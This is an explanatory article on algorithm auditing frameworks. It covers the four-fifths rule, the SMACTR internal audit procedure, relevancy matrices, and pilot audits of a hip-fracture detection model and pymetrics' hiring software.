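# Algorithm auditing frameworks and what pilot audits of real systems have taught

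## What is an algorithm audit?

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an automated system, or of how an organisation builds and runs it, against stated criteria. It ends in a report. Employers, banks, police forces and public agencies use automated systems to make or inform decisions about people. Most of those people never see how the system handled their case, and an audit lets somebody look on their behalf. A pilot audit is a trial, run to learn about the auditing method as well as the system.

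Researchers disagree about what counts as an algorithm audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of European rules on AI audits, reports that some writers use the term for a technical check, close to verification and compliance, while others use it for a systematic evaluation by outsiders that serves as a form of activism. In *Algorithm Audits*, the computer scientist Christo Wilson defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether a system does what its makers claim and whether it has hidden problems that could lead to unfairness or bias. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, requiring an external and independent auditor who judges the system against the requirements of a normative framework such as a law or a standard. These definitions share the same basic parts and differ mostly over who may do the auditing.

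### The parts, in one simple case

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Software scores and ranks their applications, and a recruiter invites the top 90 applicants to interview, of whom 50 are men and 40 are women.

The object of the audit is whatever the auditor examines. Here it could be the scoring software alone, the software together with the decision to cut the list at 90, or the whole path from advertisement to job offer. Cutting the same list at 20 might treat women quite differently, so an auditor who reports on "the ranking tool" without giving the cut-off has not fully defined the object.

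The audit next needs criteria, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits* defines as conditions on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion, using evidence obtainable in the setting of the audit. "Women advance at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men" is clear enough, whereas two honest auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether "the tool treats women fairly." The evidence requirement is probably harder to meet, because a clear criterion can still call for records that nobody kept.

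Evidence for this criterion would be a list of applicants showing each person's sex and whether they advanced. Other criteria would require source code, internal documents or interviews with the recruiter. The auditor might be an employee, a paid consultancy, a university team or a journalist.

An audit report's contents depend on its reader. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out an internal procedure in which the report collects the technical analyses and documentation so that the company can compare them with its own ethical objectives. A rejected applicant could do little with these materials. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* calls for standardised, public criteria so that an outside reader can tell exactly what the system passed.

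### Benchmarks, impact assessments, red teams and certificates

People sometimes call other evaluations of AI systems audits too, including benchmarks and impact assessments. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. Its score becomes audit evidence only once somebody has decided what score is good enough for a given use. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a system could harm and what to do about it, usually before launch. An auditor of the ranking tool could check whether the employer ever made such an assessment and whether the predicted harms occurred.

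In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to make it fail. One success proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does, and a team that finds nothing may only have run out of time or ideas. A certificate is a declaration that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It may be based on an audit, but the reader normally gets the verdict without the evidence.

In practice, audits overlap with related activities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists both certification and the search for vulnerabilities among the reasons for auditing. It also recognises prospective audits, which are proactive, alongside retrospective ones, which evaluate a system's past behaviour. A prospective audit can look much like an impact assessment. An activity counts as an audit if somebody uses evidence to judge whether stated criteria are met and reports the result.

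### Who audits, and with whose consent

An internal audit is carried out by the audited organisation's own staff, who must be separate from the team that built the system. They can see code and data before launch, when faults are still easy to fix. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* argues for internal audits but concedes that the auditors share an organisational interest with those they audit, and that the audit can become reputation management. It presents internal audits as one part of a broader system of checks.

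Terms for auditors outside the audited organisation are used inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), on US audit policy, gives the conventional scheme. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual counterparty (or someone it hires) conducts a second-party audit, and ostensibly independent parties engaged for the purpose conduct a third-party audit, typically under standards fixed in advance. Under that scheme, investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits are not conventionally audits, even though they have exposed many weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* instead calls an auditor "external" if the organisation pays it, and "third-party" only if the organisation does not hire it, as with journalists and non-profits. A consultancy that a vendor pays to examine its ranking tool is therefore a third-party auditor under only some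 definitions. The clearest approach is to call everyone outside the audited organisation a third party and to state each time who paid.

Wilson distinguishes permissionless audits, which go ahead without the company's knowledge or permission, from collaborative ones. The Gender Shades study of commercial face-analysis products, for example, did not depend on the vendors' cooperation. Cooperation lets the auditor see more, but it also gives the company bargaining power. Before Wilson's team audited the hiring company pymetrics in 2020, Wilson had to sign an agreement not to work for its competitors. The company paid the university, and the contract preserved the team's right to publish.

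### Levels of access

An auditor's access is what they may see or use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs, for example by submitting the same CV under a man's name and then a woman's to see whether its rank changes. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's inner workings, such as its weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. The auditor can then mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it slightly to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including its code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

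These types of access suit different questions and don't form a simple ranking. Comparing 50 men with 40 women requires the employer's records, which count as outside-the-box access, but not the weights or the ability to query the software. Testing with paired CVs requires only a login. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues found that recent audits of the most advanced systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and they conclude that a reader cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it. For example, finding no problem with a hundred invented CVs is different from finding no problem across every real applicant of the past year.

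### Assurance and its two levels

Most readers of an audit cannot check the system themselves, but an audit can give them assurance, which is a justified statement of confidence. The term comes from financial auditing, where shareholders rely on an accountant's opinion of financial records they never see. Accountants offer assurance at two levels.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "the tool met the criterion in all material respects". This expresses a high level of confidence but is not a guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often mainly making enquiries and looking for oddities in the figures, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the tool failed. A hurried reader can easily mistake this for the positive opinion. With the ranking tool, reasonable assurance might involve recalculating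 every selection rate from the raw applications and checking a sample of records for errors. Limited assurance might involve checking the sums in the employer's own table and questioning whoever compiled it.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring tools rely heavily on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number who applied. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

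Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, and other federal agencies adopted the rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). New York City's Local Law 144 later required audits that calculate the same ratio for hiring tools.

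The ranking tool in the example has an impact ratio of exactly four-fifths, and the 1978 text covers only ratios below and above that threshold. The agencies addressed the boundary case with an example in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 45% of American Indians, 48% of Hispanics and 51% of Black applicants, the impact ratios for the last three groups are 75%, 80% and 85%, and the rule flags only American Indians. The ranking tool therefore passes. If one fewer woman had advanced, with the men unchanged, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

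That fragility is one reason the agencies called it a "rule of thumb" rather than a legal definition. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6, and one more woman raises it to 0.8. With large groups, the rule can miss gaps that chance alone would almost never produce. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women advance, for example, the ratio is 0.84, which passes. Under the guidelines, differences based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact, and differences small enough to pass the rule may still count if they are statistically and practically significant. In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring algorithms, the EEOC repeated that the rule was only a rule of thumb and warned employers that complying with it might not be enough.

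The choice of groups matters too, because a tool can pass when women are compared with men and when ethnic groups are compared with each other, yet still disadvantage women of one ethnicity. In 1979 the agencies saw no obligation to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. The 2023 guidance gives Asian women as an example of a group that a tool could affect unlawfully.

The legal test of discrimination involves more than an impact ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, describes three steps in the statute. First, the complainant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even so, the complainant can win by showing that the employer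 refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant to the first step but does not settle it.

The same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, calls the guidelines unconstitutional, on the ground that they attach liability to effects alone and so push employers towards race-based decisions. The guidelines were still in effect on that date. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of them, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The three-step test would remain in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it.

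A subtler problem would remain however the rules changed. Raghavan and Kim observe in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* that courts use statistical tests of this sort to review past practices, whereas developers use them in advance as optimisation targets. If a vendor retrains its model until the ratio meets the 0.8 criterion on test data, an auditor who measures the same ratio on the same data will learn very little.

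### Where the method came from

The word "audit" entered this field largely from social science. In an audit study, researchers send employers or landlords pairs of applicants, real or on paper, who differ only in race or sex, and compare the responses. Urman and colleagues (2024) note that such studies are often the only reliable way to document discrimination, and that courts have held them legal despite the ethical difficulties.

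*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to internet platforms. The platform takes the employer's place, and the researcher varies what it receives. The paper grouped audit designs by how researchers get the data: reading the code, asking users what they saw, sending automated queries, creating fake accounts, or recruiting real people to run the tests. Most of these designs don't need the platform's permission, which researchers didn't expect to get. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that what platforms show people changes and does not last. A researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing something else.

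The procedures used in algorithm auditing come from older industrial practice. Companies in finance, aviation, chemicals, food and pharmaceuticals had long used internal audits to control quality and risk, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* cites their record as evidence that such audits can work.

### What a pilot can teach

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, found little agreement about what a regulator's inspection of an online platform would involve, what the regulator should inspect, or which methods would be available. More writing can narrow such disagreements, but some facts come out only when someone attempts an audit. For example, a person can write a framework that lists the evidence an auditor needs without finding out whether anyone holds it.

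The employer using the ranking tool may never have recorded its applicants' ethnicity. The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep such data, and federal agencies may infer adverse impact from its absence if a group is also under-represented in the job. An auditor with no enforcement powers can infer nothing from the missing data. An auditor may also need both the model, which the vendor typically holds, and the record of who advanced, which the employer holds. The two may not cooperate, because their interests differ. Under the EEOC's 2023 guidance, an employer could be liable for a tool's effects even if the vendor had wrongly vouched for it. An audit also requires fees and staff time on both sides, which nobody can estimate well until a few audits have taken place.

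Some criteria give unreliable results when a group in the data is very small. Suppose that three of the 200 applicants belong to one ethnic group, and that the largest group advances at a rate of 0.5. If one of the three advances, the small group's impact ratio is 0.67 and it is flagged. If two advance, the small group has the highest rate, and the largest group is flagged instead, with a ratio of 0.75. The 1979 guidance avoids this by not requiring employers to do the calculation for groups that make up less than about 2% of the labour force or the applicants. The 1978 text lets agencies consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere, but an auditor with a few weeks and one employer's records may have neither kind of data.

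## How did researchers turn auditing into a step-by-step procedure?

In January 2020, eight researchers at Google and one at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google, published a procedure for auditing an AI product before launch. They named it SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Every stage produces or gathers artifacts, which can be any documents or records about the system.

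At least 63 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, but companies had no proven method for turning a principle such as fairness into something an employee could check. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and their colleagues addressed this problem in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* with an audit process called SMACTR. A separate team of employees compares the product, and the decisions that shaped it, with the company's own principles. The researchers call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they wanted it to slow development down.

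### Tools from aerospace, medicine and finance

Much of SMACTR comes from industries with a longer record of auditing. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team lists the ways a design could fail, works out what each failure would cause, and deals with the worst ones first. For software that ranks job applicants, one entry might be that the software treats a two-year career break as missing experience, so mothers fall below the cut-off. Makers of chemicals and medical devices use FMEA too, but Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to apply it to the ethical risks of large-scale AI products.

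The team scores the failures to decide which are worst. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which adapts SMACTR for health care, describes three elements of the score: how severe the effects would be, how often the failure would occur, and how well existing checks would catch it in time. The team combines these, typically by multiplying them, into a risk priority number. In the paper's main example, severity and occurrence each run from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 means possible injury or death, and an occurrence of 4 means several times a day.

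If a team multiplies those two scores, a failure that could kill a patient but happens at most once in six months gets 4 × 1 = 4. A trivial failure that happens all day gets the same score (1 × 4), though few doctors would call the two equally urgent. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. They use it to rank risks for attention, but a tie like this one suggests that even the ranking should be reviewed.

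SMACTR's own risk chart is coarser, with each risk marked high, mid or low. Auditors estimate likelihood from how often a failure turns up in their tests, and severity from interviews and an earlier assessment of the product's social impact. Failures that are both likely and dangerous rank highest.

SMACTR takes the design history file from medical devices. US rules in force in 2020 required manufacturers to record every stage of a device's design, including reviews, tests and changes. SMACTR includes an equivalent file for the algorithm, so that people can later reconstruct the key decisions. Device makers also had to state an intended use. Raji and colleagues give the example of a tongue depressor and a Popsicle stick, two pieces of wood that differ mainly in their intended use. Similarly, an algorithm that identifies cats becomes much riskier when used to identify tumours.

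Researchers borrowed the model of the internal auditor from finance. This is an employee who checks whether the organisation's controls work as intended and has free access to records, staff and outsourced work. When automated accounting arrived in the 1950s, financial auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". In the 1970s, a corporate scandal and a new US law put more pressure on them to examine the systems themselves.

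These industries also write down requirements before they build, so an auditor can trace a fault back to a decision. Many AI developers don't do this. They tend to work in quick cycles and may never write the requirements down, which leaves the auditor with much less to trace.

### The five stages and two invented clients

To explain the stages, Raji and colleagues invent a software consultancy, Company X, whose principles cover transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. They also invent two clients. One, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when a customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to software that real child-welfare agencies have tried.

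| Stage | Product and engineering teams provide | Auditors write |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of principles; product requirements | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing design records; interviews | Map of the people involved; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Model cards; datasheets | Checklist of required documents |
| Testing | Access to the system | Test results; ethical risk chart |
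| Reflection | Their share of a joint mitigation plan | Their share of the plan; summary report |

In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and how similar products have fared, and they do little work on the software itself. The ethical review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers cannot easily see their own assumptions. The photo booth looks harmless at this stage because the worst likely outcome is a disappointed or excluded customer, whereas a bad child-abuse screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

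In the mapping stage, which also involves no tests, the auditors find out who built what, interview those people, review the existing records and start the FMEA. Interviews can reveal choices that don't show up in the performance figures. For example, an engineer who tunes the child-abuse tool has to trade false alarms against missed cases. False alarms overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The engineer may have made this value judgment without consulting anyone. For the photo booth, the FMEA identifies people whom the camera might fail to photograph: autistic customers, people from cultures with more formal habits of smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait.

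Next, the auditors collect documents, including model cards and datasheets. A model card is a short account of how a model works, what its makers intend it for and how it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was assembled. The smile detector's model card warns that a user might mistake a smile for happiness. The datasheet for its training images, a public collection of celebrity faces, lists 77.8% of the people as 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the product team to write it retrospectively or write it themselves. A document written later is not as good as a record from the time, because people may not remember why they made a choice.

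The auditors do most of their practical work in the testing stage. They choose inputs that should provoke the failures listed in the FMEA, such as faces likely to confuse the smile detector. For the child-abuse tool, they vary the profiles of families to see whether the model has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. The risk chart marks privacy as a risk for both clients, because one system processes faces and the other data about children. In the story, the booth also turns out to work less well for some under-represented groups.

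In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a mitigation plan. For the photo booth, they could retrain the model on more varied faces, treat a smile as a pose rather than an emotion, leave the automatic trigger off until the customer agrees to it, and add a notice about how the booth stores faces. Company X could then approve the product. The child-abuse tool is harder to fix, and Company X may suspend or cancel it after asking whether anyone should build such a tool and whether this team could carry out the necessary mitigations. Ordinary quality control usually assumes that the product should be built, but a SMACTR audit can end with a recommendation not to build it.

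### What an invented pilot leaves open

The paper describes Company X as piloting SMACTR, but nobody ran this pilot on a live system or a real client. Raji and colleagues supply a worked example for the photo booth, with templates for most of the documents. It leaves out the experimental results, interview transcripts, design history file and summary report, which are largely the parts that would need a real organisation. The example shows how the documents fit together, but it cannot show whether busy engineers would answer the auditors' questions, how many weeks the work would take, or whether a manager would turn away a paying client.

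The paper also does not set a limit on how much the smile detector's performance may differ between groups. Raji and colleagues raise this question and suggest that the field could develop tolerances like those in safety engineering. According to *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of the field, auditors' standards range from loosely worded principles to precise thresholds such as the four-fifths rule. SMACTR starts near the vague end of this range, with principles such as justice.

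Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues make a related criticism in *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a study led from Volkswagen's machine-learning laboratory. They consider it "debatable" whether the procedure can reveal if a system is really ethical, because the people involved choose the principles themselves. A company with undemanding principles could pass its own audit without being dishonest.

### Linking test results to people

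In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021) considered SMACTR and several other proposals too general to use without further guidance. They thought the more technical alternatives paid too little attention to the people affected. Their own instrument focuses on how an auditor gets from a test result to a conclusion about who might be harmed.

The auditor starts with the purpose of the audit and the setting in which people use the system. The same software can do different amounts of harm depending on how people use it. A loan officer, for example, might treat a risk score as one consideration among many or as the final word. The auditor then lists everyone the system could affect and their interests, splitting broad groups such as "applicants" where the effects differ. Separately, the auditor scores the system on 13 metrics in five categories: bias, effectiveness, transparency,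 direct impacts, and security and access.

A relevancy matrix connects the two lists. Each cell records how much a poor score on one metric would threaten one interest. Brown and colleagues give the example of software that grades student essays. Social bias in the grades has low relevance to a student's privacy but high relevance to non-discrimination. Openness about how the software collects and uses data has high relevance to privacy and medium relevance to non-discrimination, because the software might learn from student data in ways that make a bias worse.

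A small matrix for the ranking tool might look like this, with illustrative scores and ratings:

| Interest | Societal bias (score: good) | Stability (score: poor) | Openness about data use (score: poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants: equal treatment | High | Medium | Medium |
| Applicants: privacy | Low | Low | High |
| Employer: finding capable staff | Medium | High | Low |

Stability means that trivial changes to a CV, such as a different font, do not change its rank. The auditor looks for cells that combine a poor score with high relevance, and finds two. Applicants do not know what the tool does with their data, which threatens their privacy. The tool also changes candidates' ranks over trivial differences, which threatens the employer's interest in finding capable staff. An audit that calculated only the impact ratio would have missed both problems.

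However, the conclusions depend heavily on the ratings. If another auditor decides that arbitrary reshuffling denies applicants equal treatment and changes that cell from medium to high, the report will list a threat to equal treatment even though the software is the same. Brown and colleagues want auditors to justify each rating in writing and score metrics against standard rubrics, but they leave those rubrics for later work and call their framework a sketch. They also admit that two of the metrics, potential for abuse and infringement of legal rights, fit badly. An auditor has to consider people's interests to score either one, while the method tries to keep interests and metrics separate until the matrix joins them. All three authors later helped develop the criterion audit, which relies on more exact requirements.

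A regulator needs only the rows of the matrix for interests it has legal authority to protect. A company managing its own risks would want an explanation for every poor score with high relevance, including those that no law covers.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, uses a simpler table called the ethical matrix, with groups of people as rows and concerns as columns. For the ranking tool, the rows might be women, older applicants, recruiters and the vendor, and the columns might be wrongful rejection, privacy and legal liability. Each cell holds a judgement about how serious the concern is for that group. Since the table has no technical metrics, a team can complete it before running any tests and use the most worrying cells to choose what to test. The relevancy matrix takes more work because the auditor must also score the system, but it shows more clearly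 how a measurement leads to a finding.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* similarly recommends starting by working out how a system could hurt particular people in a particular use, then finding a way to monitor for that harm. For large language models, an auditor would do this one application at a time, starting with the highest-stakes ones.

### Should companies audit themselves?

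Under SMACTR, the company's own employees make the judgements. Raji and colleagues favour this because employees have early access, which can include training data and unfinished models that companies tend to guard from outsiders as trade secrets. Employees can also trace a bad result to the decision behind it and recommend changes to how the whole organisation develops software.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that outsiders can lack a great deal of information even when they have source code. The social network X had voluntarily published about 615,000 lines of code from the system that chooses posts for its users. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision backwards through the code from the user's feed. They reached 13 dead ends, where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The components that filter and rank posts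 were among the hardest to inspect. Internal auditors could have asked X's engineers for the missing pieces during SMACTR's mapping and artifact stages. Bekavac and Mayer note that SMACTR assumes this kind of cooperation.

The argument against internal audits is that auditors share an interest with their company, which may lead them to soften a finding. The company may also ignore what they report. In Tech Brew's *How Are We Fighting Their Bias?* (2020), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that research and advocacy organisations had carried out the audits with the most impact on systemic change. Timnit Gebru and Raji, who both helped write SMACTR, had worked on audits of that kind. Gebru co-wrote the Gender Shades study of face-analysis products, and Raji co-wrote a follow-up on how the companies responded. Benbouzid and colleagues see merit in both internal and third-party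 audits. Third-party audits cost more but earn more trust, especially for riskier systems, while internal audits encourage companies to produce the documents that any auditor will need.

Raji and colleagues reply that a fixed, thorough procedure can still give the results some authority. They cite surveys of tax compliance in which companies were more likely to respect an audit and pay what they owed when the tax authority followed a settled method. The comparison doesn't quite answer the objection, because tax inspectors work for the state and need to convince the company, whereas internal auditors work for the company and may fail to convince people outside it.

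Their stronger answer is that internal audits leave documents that outside auditors can check, but this works only if someone outside the company sees them. SMACTR auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and product team, and the procedure does not require the company to share them with anyone else.

### SMACTR on real software

Researchers soon tried SMACTR on actual models. *A working example on auditing algorithms* (2020), a student thesis from the Netherlands, applied it to RobBERT, a Dutch language model adapted to classify text by sentiment. The thesis concluded that internal audits could become part of software development and help catch harmful behaviour early.

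Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) reported more specific findings in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, which used a modified version of SMACTR on a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Its developers had trained the model on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and had not yet put it into clinical use. The model was excellent by conventional measures. On 400 test images, half of them showing fractures, it scored 0.994 for its ability to tell a fracture from a healthy hip, against 0.969 for five radiologists, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

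The audit looked for the worst mistakes behind that average. The team ranked possible failures by severity and likelihood, leaving out ease of detection because the existing clinical routine would not easily catch most of them. A radiologist then examined all ten errors the model had made in the 400 images, a rate of 2.5%. Bones with unusual shapes or textures seemed to come up too often among the errors. The team went back through the images and found six such cases, three of which the model had misread, an error rate of 50%. The model had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would probably have spotted easily.

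Six images are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. By a standard calculation, three errors in six are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 88%. The team also picked out this group after seeing the errors, which makes a high error rate more likely to arise by chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that such findings may be statistically unreliable, and they present the audit as a search for possible dangers that later studies should confirm. Liu and colleagues report that the audit's recommendations were to monitor these cases and, if the problem proved real, to exclude deformed bones from the model's intended use. The developers planned to run a randomised trial next.

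Alongside the audit, the team tested the model on data from another site, a practice called external validation, and found what may be a more serious fault. On 81 images from Stanford University's hospital, with the same cut-off for declaring a fracture, the model caught only 75% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this drop would make the system unusable at Stanford without adjustment. Good conventional testing would have revealed this problem without SMACTR, but the audit itself found the model's weakness on unusual bones, which the overall scores had hidden.

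The trial also departed from SMACTR because its auditor, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, had helped to build the model, whereas an internal audit requires auditors to be separate from developers. The audit still produced unflattering results, perhaps because academics can publish a weakness as a finding, while a vendor has less reason to do so. The team could not check whether the model worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups, because the hospital data did not record race or ethnicity.

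Liu and colleagues used this experience to divide the work between developers and hospitals. A developer can retrain a model, while a hospital can restrict its use, add human checks or withdraw it. They did not settle who should lead the audit, since few people have both the clinical and the computing skills. A later review, *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, describes recommended audits as following much the same stages as SMACTR. It found no agreed guidance on which roles an audit team needs and no formal rule on how often to repeat an audit.

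Benbouzid and colleagues wrote their own procedure, meant for outside auditors as well as internal ones and for any point in a system's life, and tried it on two systems still in development. One recommends settings for a safety-critical component to engineers, who make the final choice. This system was close to market, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. It also did not log which recommendation an engineer chose, so nobody could tell whether engineers relied on it too much.

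The other system was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people and halts a rehabilitation exercise if the patient's face shows pain. The module was so early in development that its developers did not yet have enough records on its data and models for a full audit. Benbouzid and colleagues concluded that auditors should check what evidence exists before planning an audit, and start talking to developers early, because the causes of a failure become harder to trace as a project goes on.

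## What happened when academics audited a commercial hiring system?

In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists from Northeastern University in Boston audited software that a start-up called pymetrics was selling to employers to screen job applicants. Unlike the hip-fracture model, which had not reached patients when its developers audited it, this software was already affecting who got interviews. The auditors were outsiders but could read the source code, an arrangement that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call a cooperative audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They thought theirs might be the first publicly documented cooperative audit of algorithmic fairness.

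Four of that paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the Northeastern team states that the company's staff did not alter the methods or results. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe the tests more fully in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, a report that the auditors wrote alone.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

Pymetrics built a separate model for each job at each employer. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in that job played twelve short games based on psychology experiments. The software turned their play into 64 measurements, which pymetrics called traits. Pymetrics then trained the model to tell these employees apart from a sample of earlier players chosen to resemble the likely applicants. Applicants played the same games, and the model scored them on how closely they resembled the best performers.

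Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and ethnicity. The software searched combinations of traits for a model that predicted well and kept the impact ratio at 0.8 or above, as the four-fifths rule suggests. If it found none, pymetrics did not release a model and might ask the employer to reconsider which employees counted as its best.

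The ratio depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. By default, pymetrics recommended applicants above the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th, and it tested models at both points. For example, if 52% of the men and 48% of the women in the test group score above the 50th percentile, and 33% and 27% score above the 70th, the ratios are 0.92 and 0.82, so the model passes. But if 12% of the men and 8% of the women score above the 90th, the ratio there is only 0.67. An employer who interviewed only the top tenth would see that gap, but the standard test would not detect it.

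### Who paid and who controlled the results

Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics required the company to pay $104,465 for the audit, in three roughly equal instalments. Wilson and colleagues knew taking the money would cast doubt on their objectivity, but they thought working for free would exploit the graduate students on the team and set a precedent few other auditors could afford to follow.

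As a compromise, the university received the money as a grant that did not depend on the findings. The auditors also report that all the money arrived before they delivered their results. This safeguard depended partly on timing, because the contract let pymetrics pay the third instalment up to 30 days after the planned end of the work.

The company could read anything the team planned to publish 30 days before it came out. It could ask the auditors to remove trade secrets, and it could start fixing any fault they found and have them describe the fix alongside the finding. It could not edit the results or block publication. pymetrics asked for one removal, so the public audit report lacks the section on how the company trained models. The joint paper includes a version of that section without the trade secrets.

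The auditors received eight of the notebooks (files that combine code, results and comments) in which pymetrics built its models. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from finished client projects, including one with all its data. pymetrics drew five of these at random, so the auditors had to trust that the sample was fair. They later watched an employee build and release a model, and the process matched what they had studied.

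The team kept its choice of tests only partly secret from the company. The contract had already defined fairness as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and barred the release of models that fell short. It also gave an example of the artificial data the auditors might use, a training group made up entirely of white men.

### What the five tests found

The auditors read the code line by line and found that it applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups. They then checked whether the models used sex or ethnicity directly to score people. The training data contained neither, nor any obvious stand-in such as a postcode. Only the test group's data included sex and ethnicity, and pymetrics used that information to choose which traits and models to use.

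For the third question, the auditors tested whether an employer could deliberately get a biased model by submitting misleading data about its best staff, for example by overrepresenting white men or by having one employee play the games 50 times under different names. They created artificial data of this kind and ran it through the software. Sometimes the search found no acceptable model, and sometimes it found one that met the rule despite the bad data. The attack failed in both cases because the notebook always ran the fairness test.

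The fourth question was whether pymetrics's own staff could release a biased model, by accident or on purpose. The auditors found a gap in the software, which let a data scientist train a model, skip the fairness test and upload the model for clients to use. The company's servers did not repeat the test. Instead, the company required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copying in figures such as each group's pass rate, and a second data scientist reviewed it. Wilson and colleagues judged this adequate because a deliberate release would take two people working together. They based that judgement on the checklist's design, and they do not report checking how carefully reviewers had completed past ones.

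For the last question, the auditors looked for hidden assumptions in how pymetrics prepared its data, concentrating on missing values. About a quarter of the 10,786 players in the test group had no value for at least one trait, often because they had skipped a game or part of one. pymetrics filled each gap with the trait's median among all players. Black players tended to have more gaps than others, and typical values for many traits differed between demographic groups.

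Together, these two facts could distort the fairness test. If the median for some trait is 50 among all players but 40 among Black players, a Black player with a missing value gets a 50, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. A model could then pass the test on the filled-in data but fail it on the true data.

To find out how much this mattered, the auditors took the 8,120 players with complete data, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values and filled the gaps using seven methods. The median, which the company had used, reproduced the original data least accurately. The auditors then retested the model from the complete client project on test data filled in by each method. It met the four-fifths rule every time, at all cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so the company's use of the median had not changed the verdict on this model.

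The auditors also trained new models on data filled in by the other methods. One was fairer than the original at the 80th percentile but recognised fewer of the employer's best performers (68%, down from 75%). Another was about as fair as the original and recognised slightly more of them (77%). In their own report, the auditors suggest that the second model's method may be the best choice but warn that the result might not hold for other clients. The joint paper, however, omits these figures and states that the team found no alternative that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. Neither publication mentions pymetrics changing its method.

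The auditors could not rule out a sampling problem in the fairness test. It used people who had already played the games and had volunteered their sex and ethnicity, and they may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. pymetrics supplied an internal study suggesting that willingness to give this information did not vary much between groups, and figures showing that its players came from 191 countries. Wilson and colleagues found this evidence somewhat reassuring. They also pointed out that pymetrics retested its models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but they had not audited this retesting and relied on the company's account of it.

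### What the auditors did not examine

The biggest question the audit left out was whether the games measure anything that matters at work. As computer scientists, the auditors considered themselves unqualified to judge this. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation on the subject, and they urged the company to publish the results.

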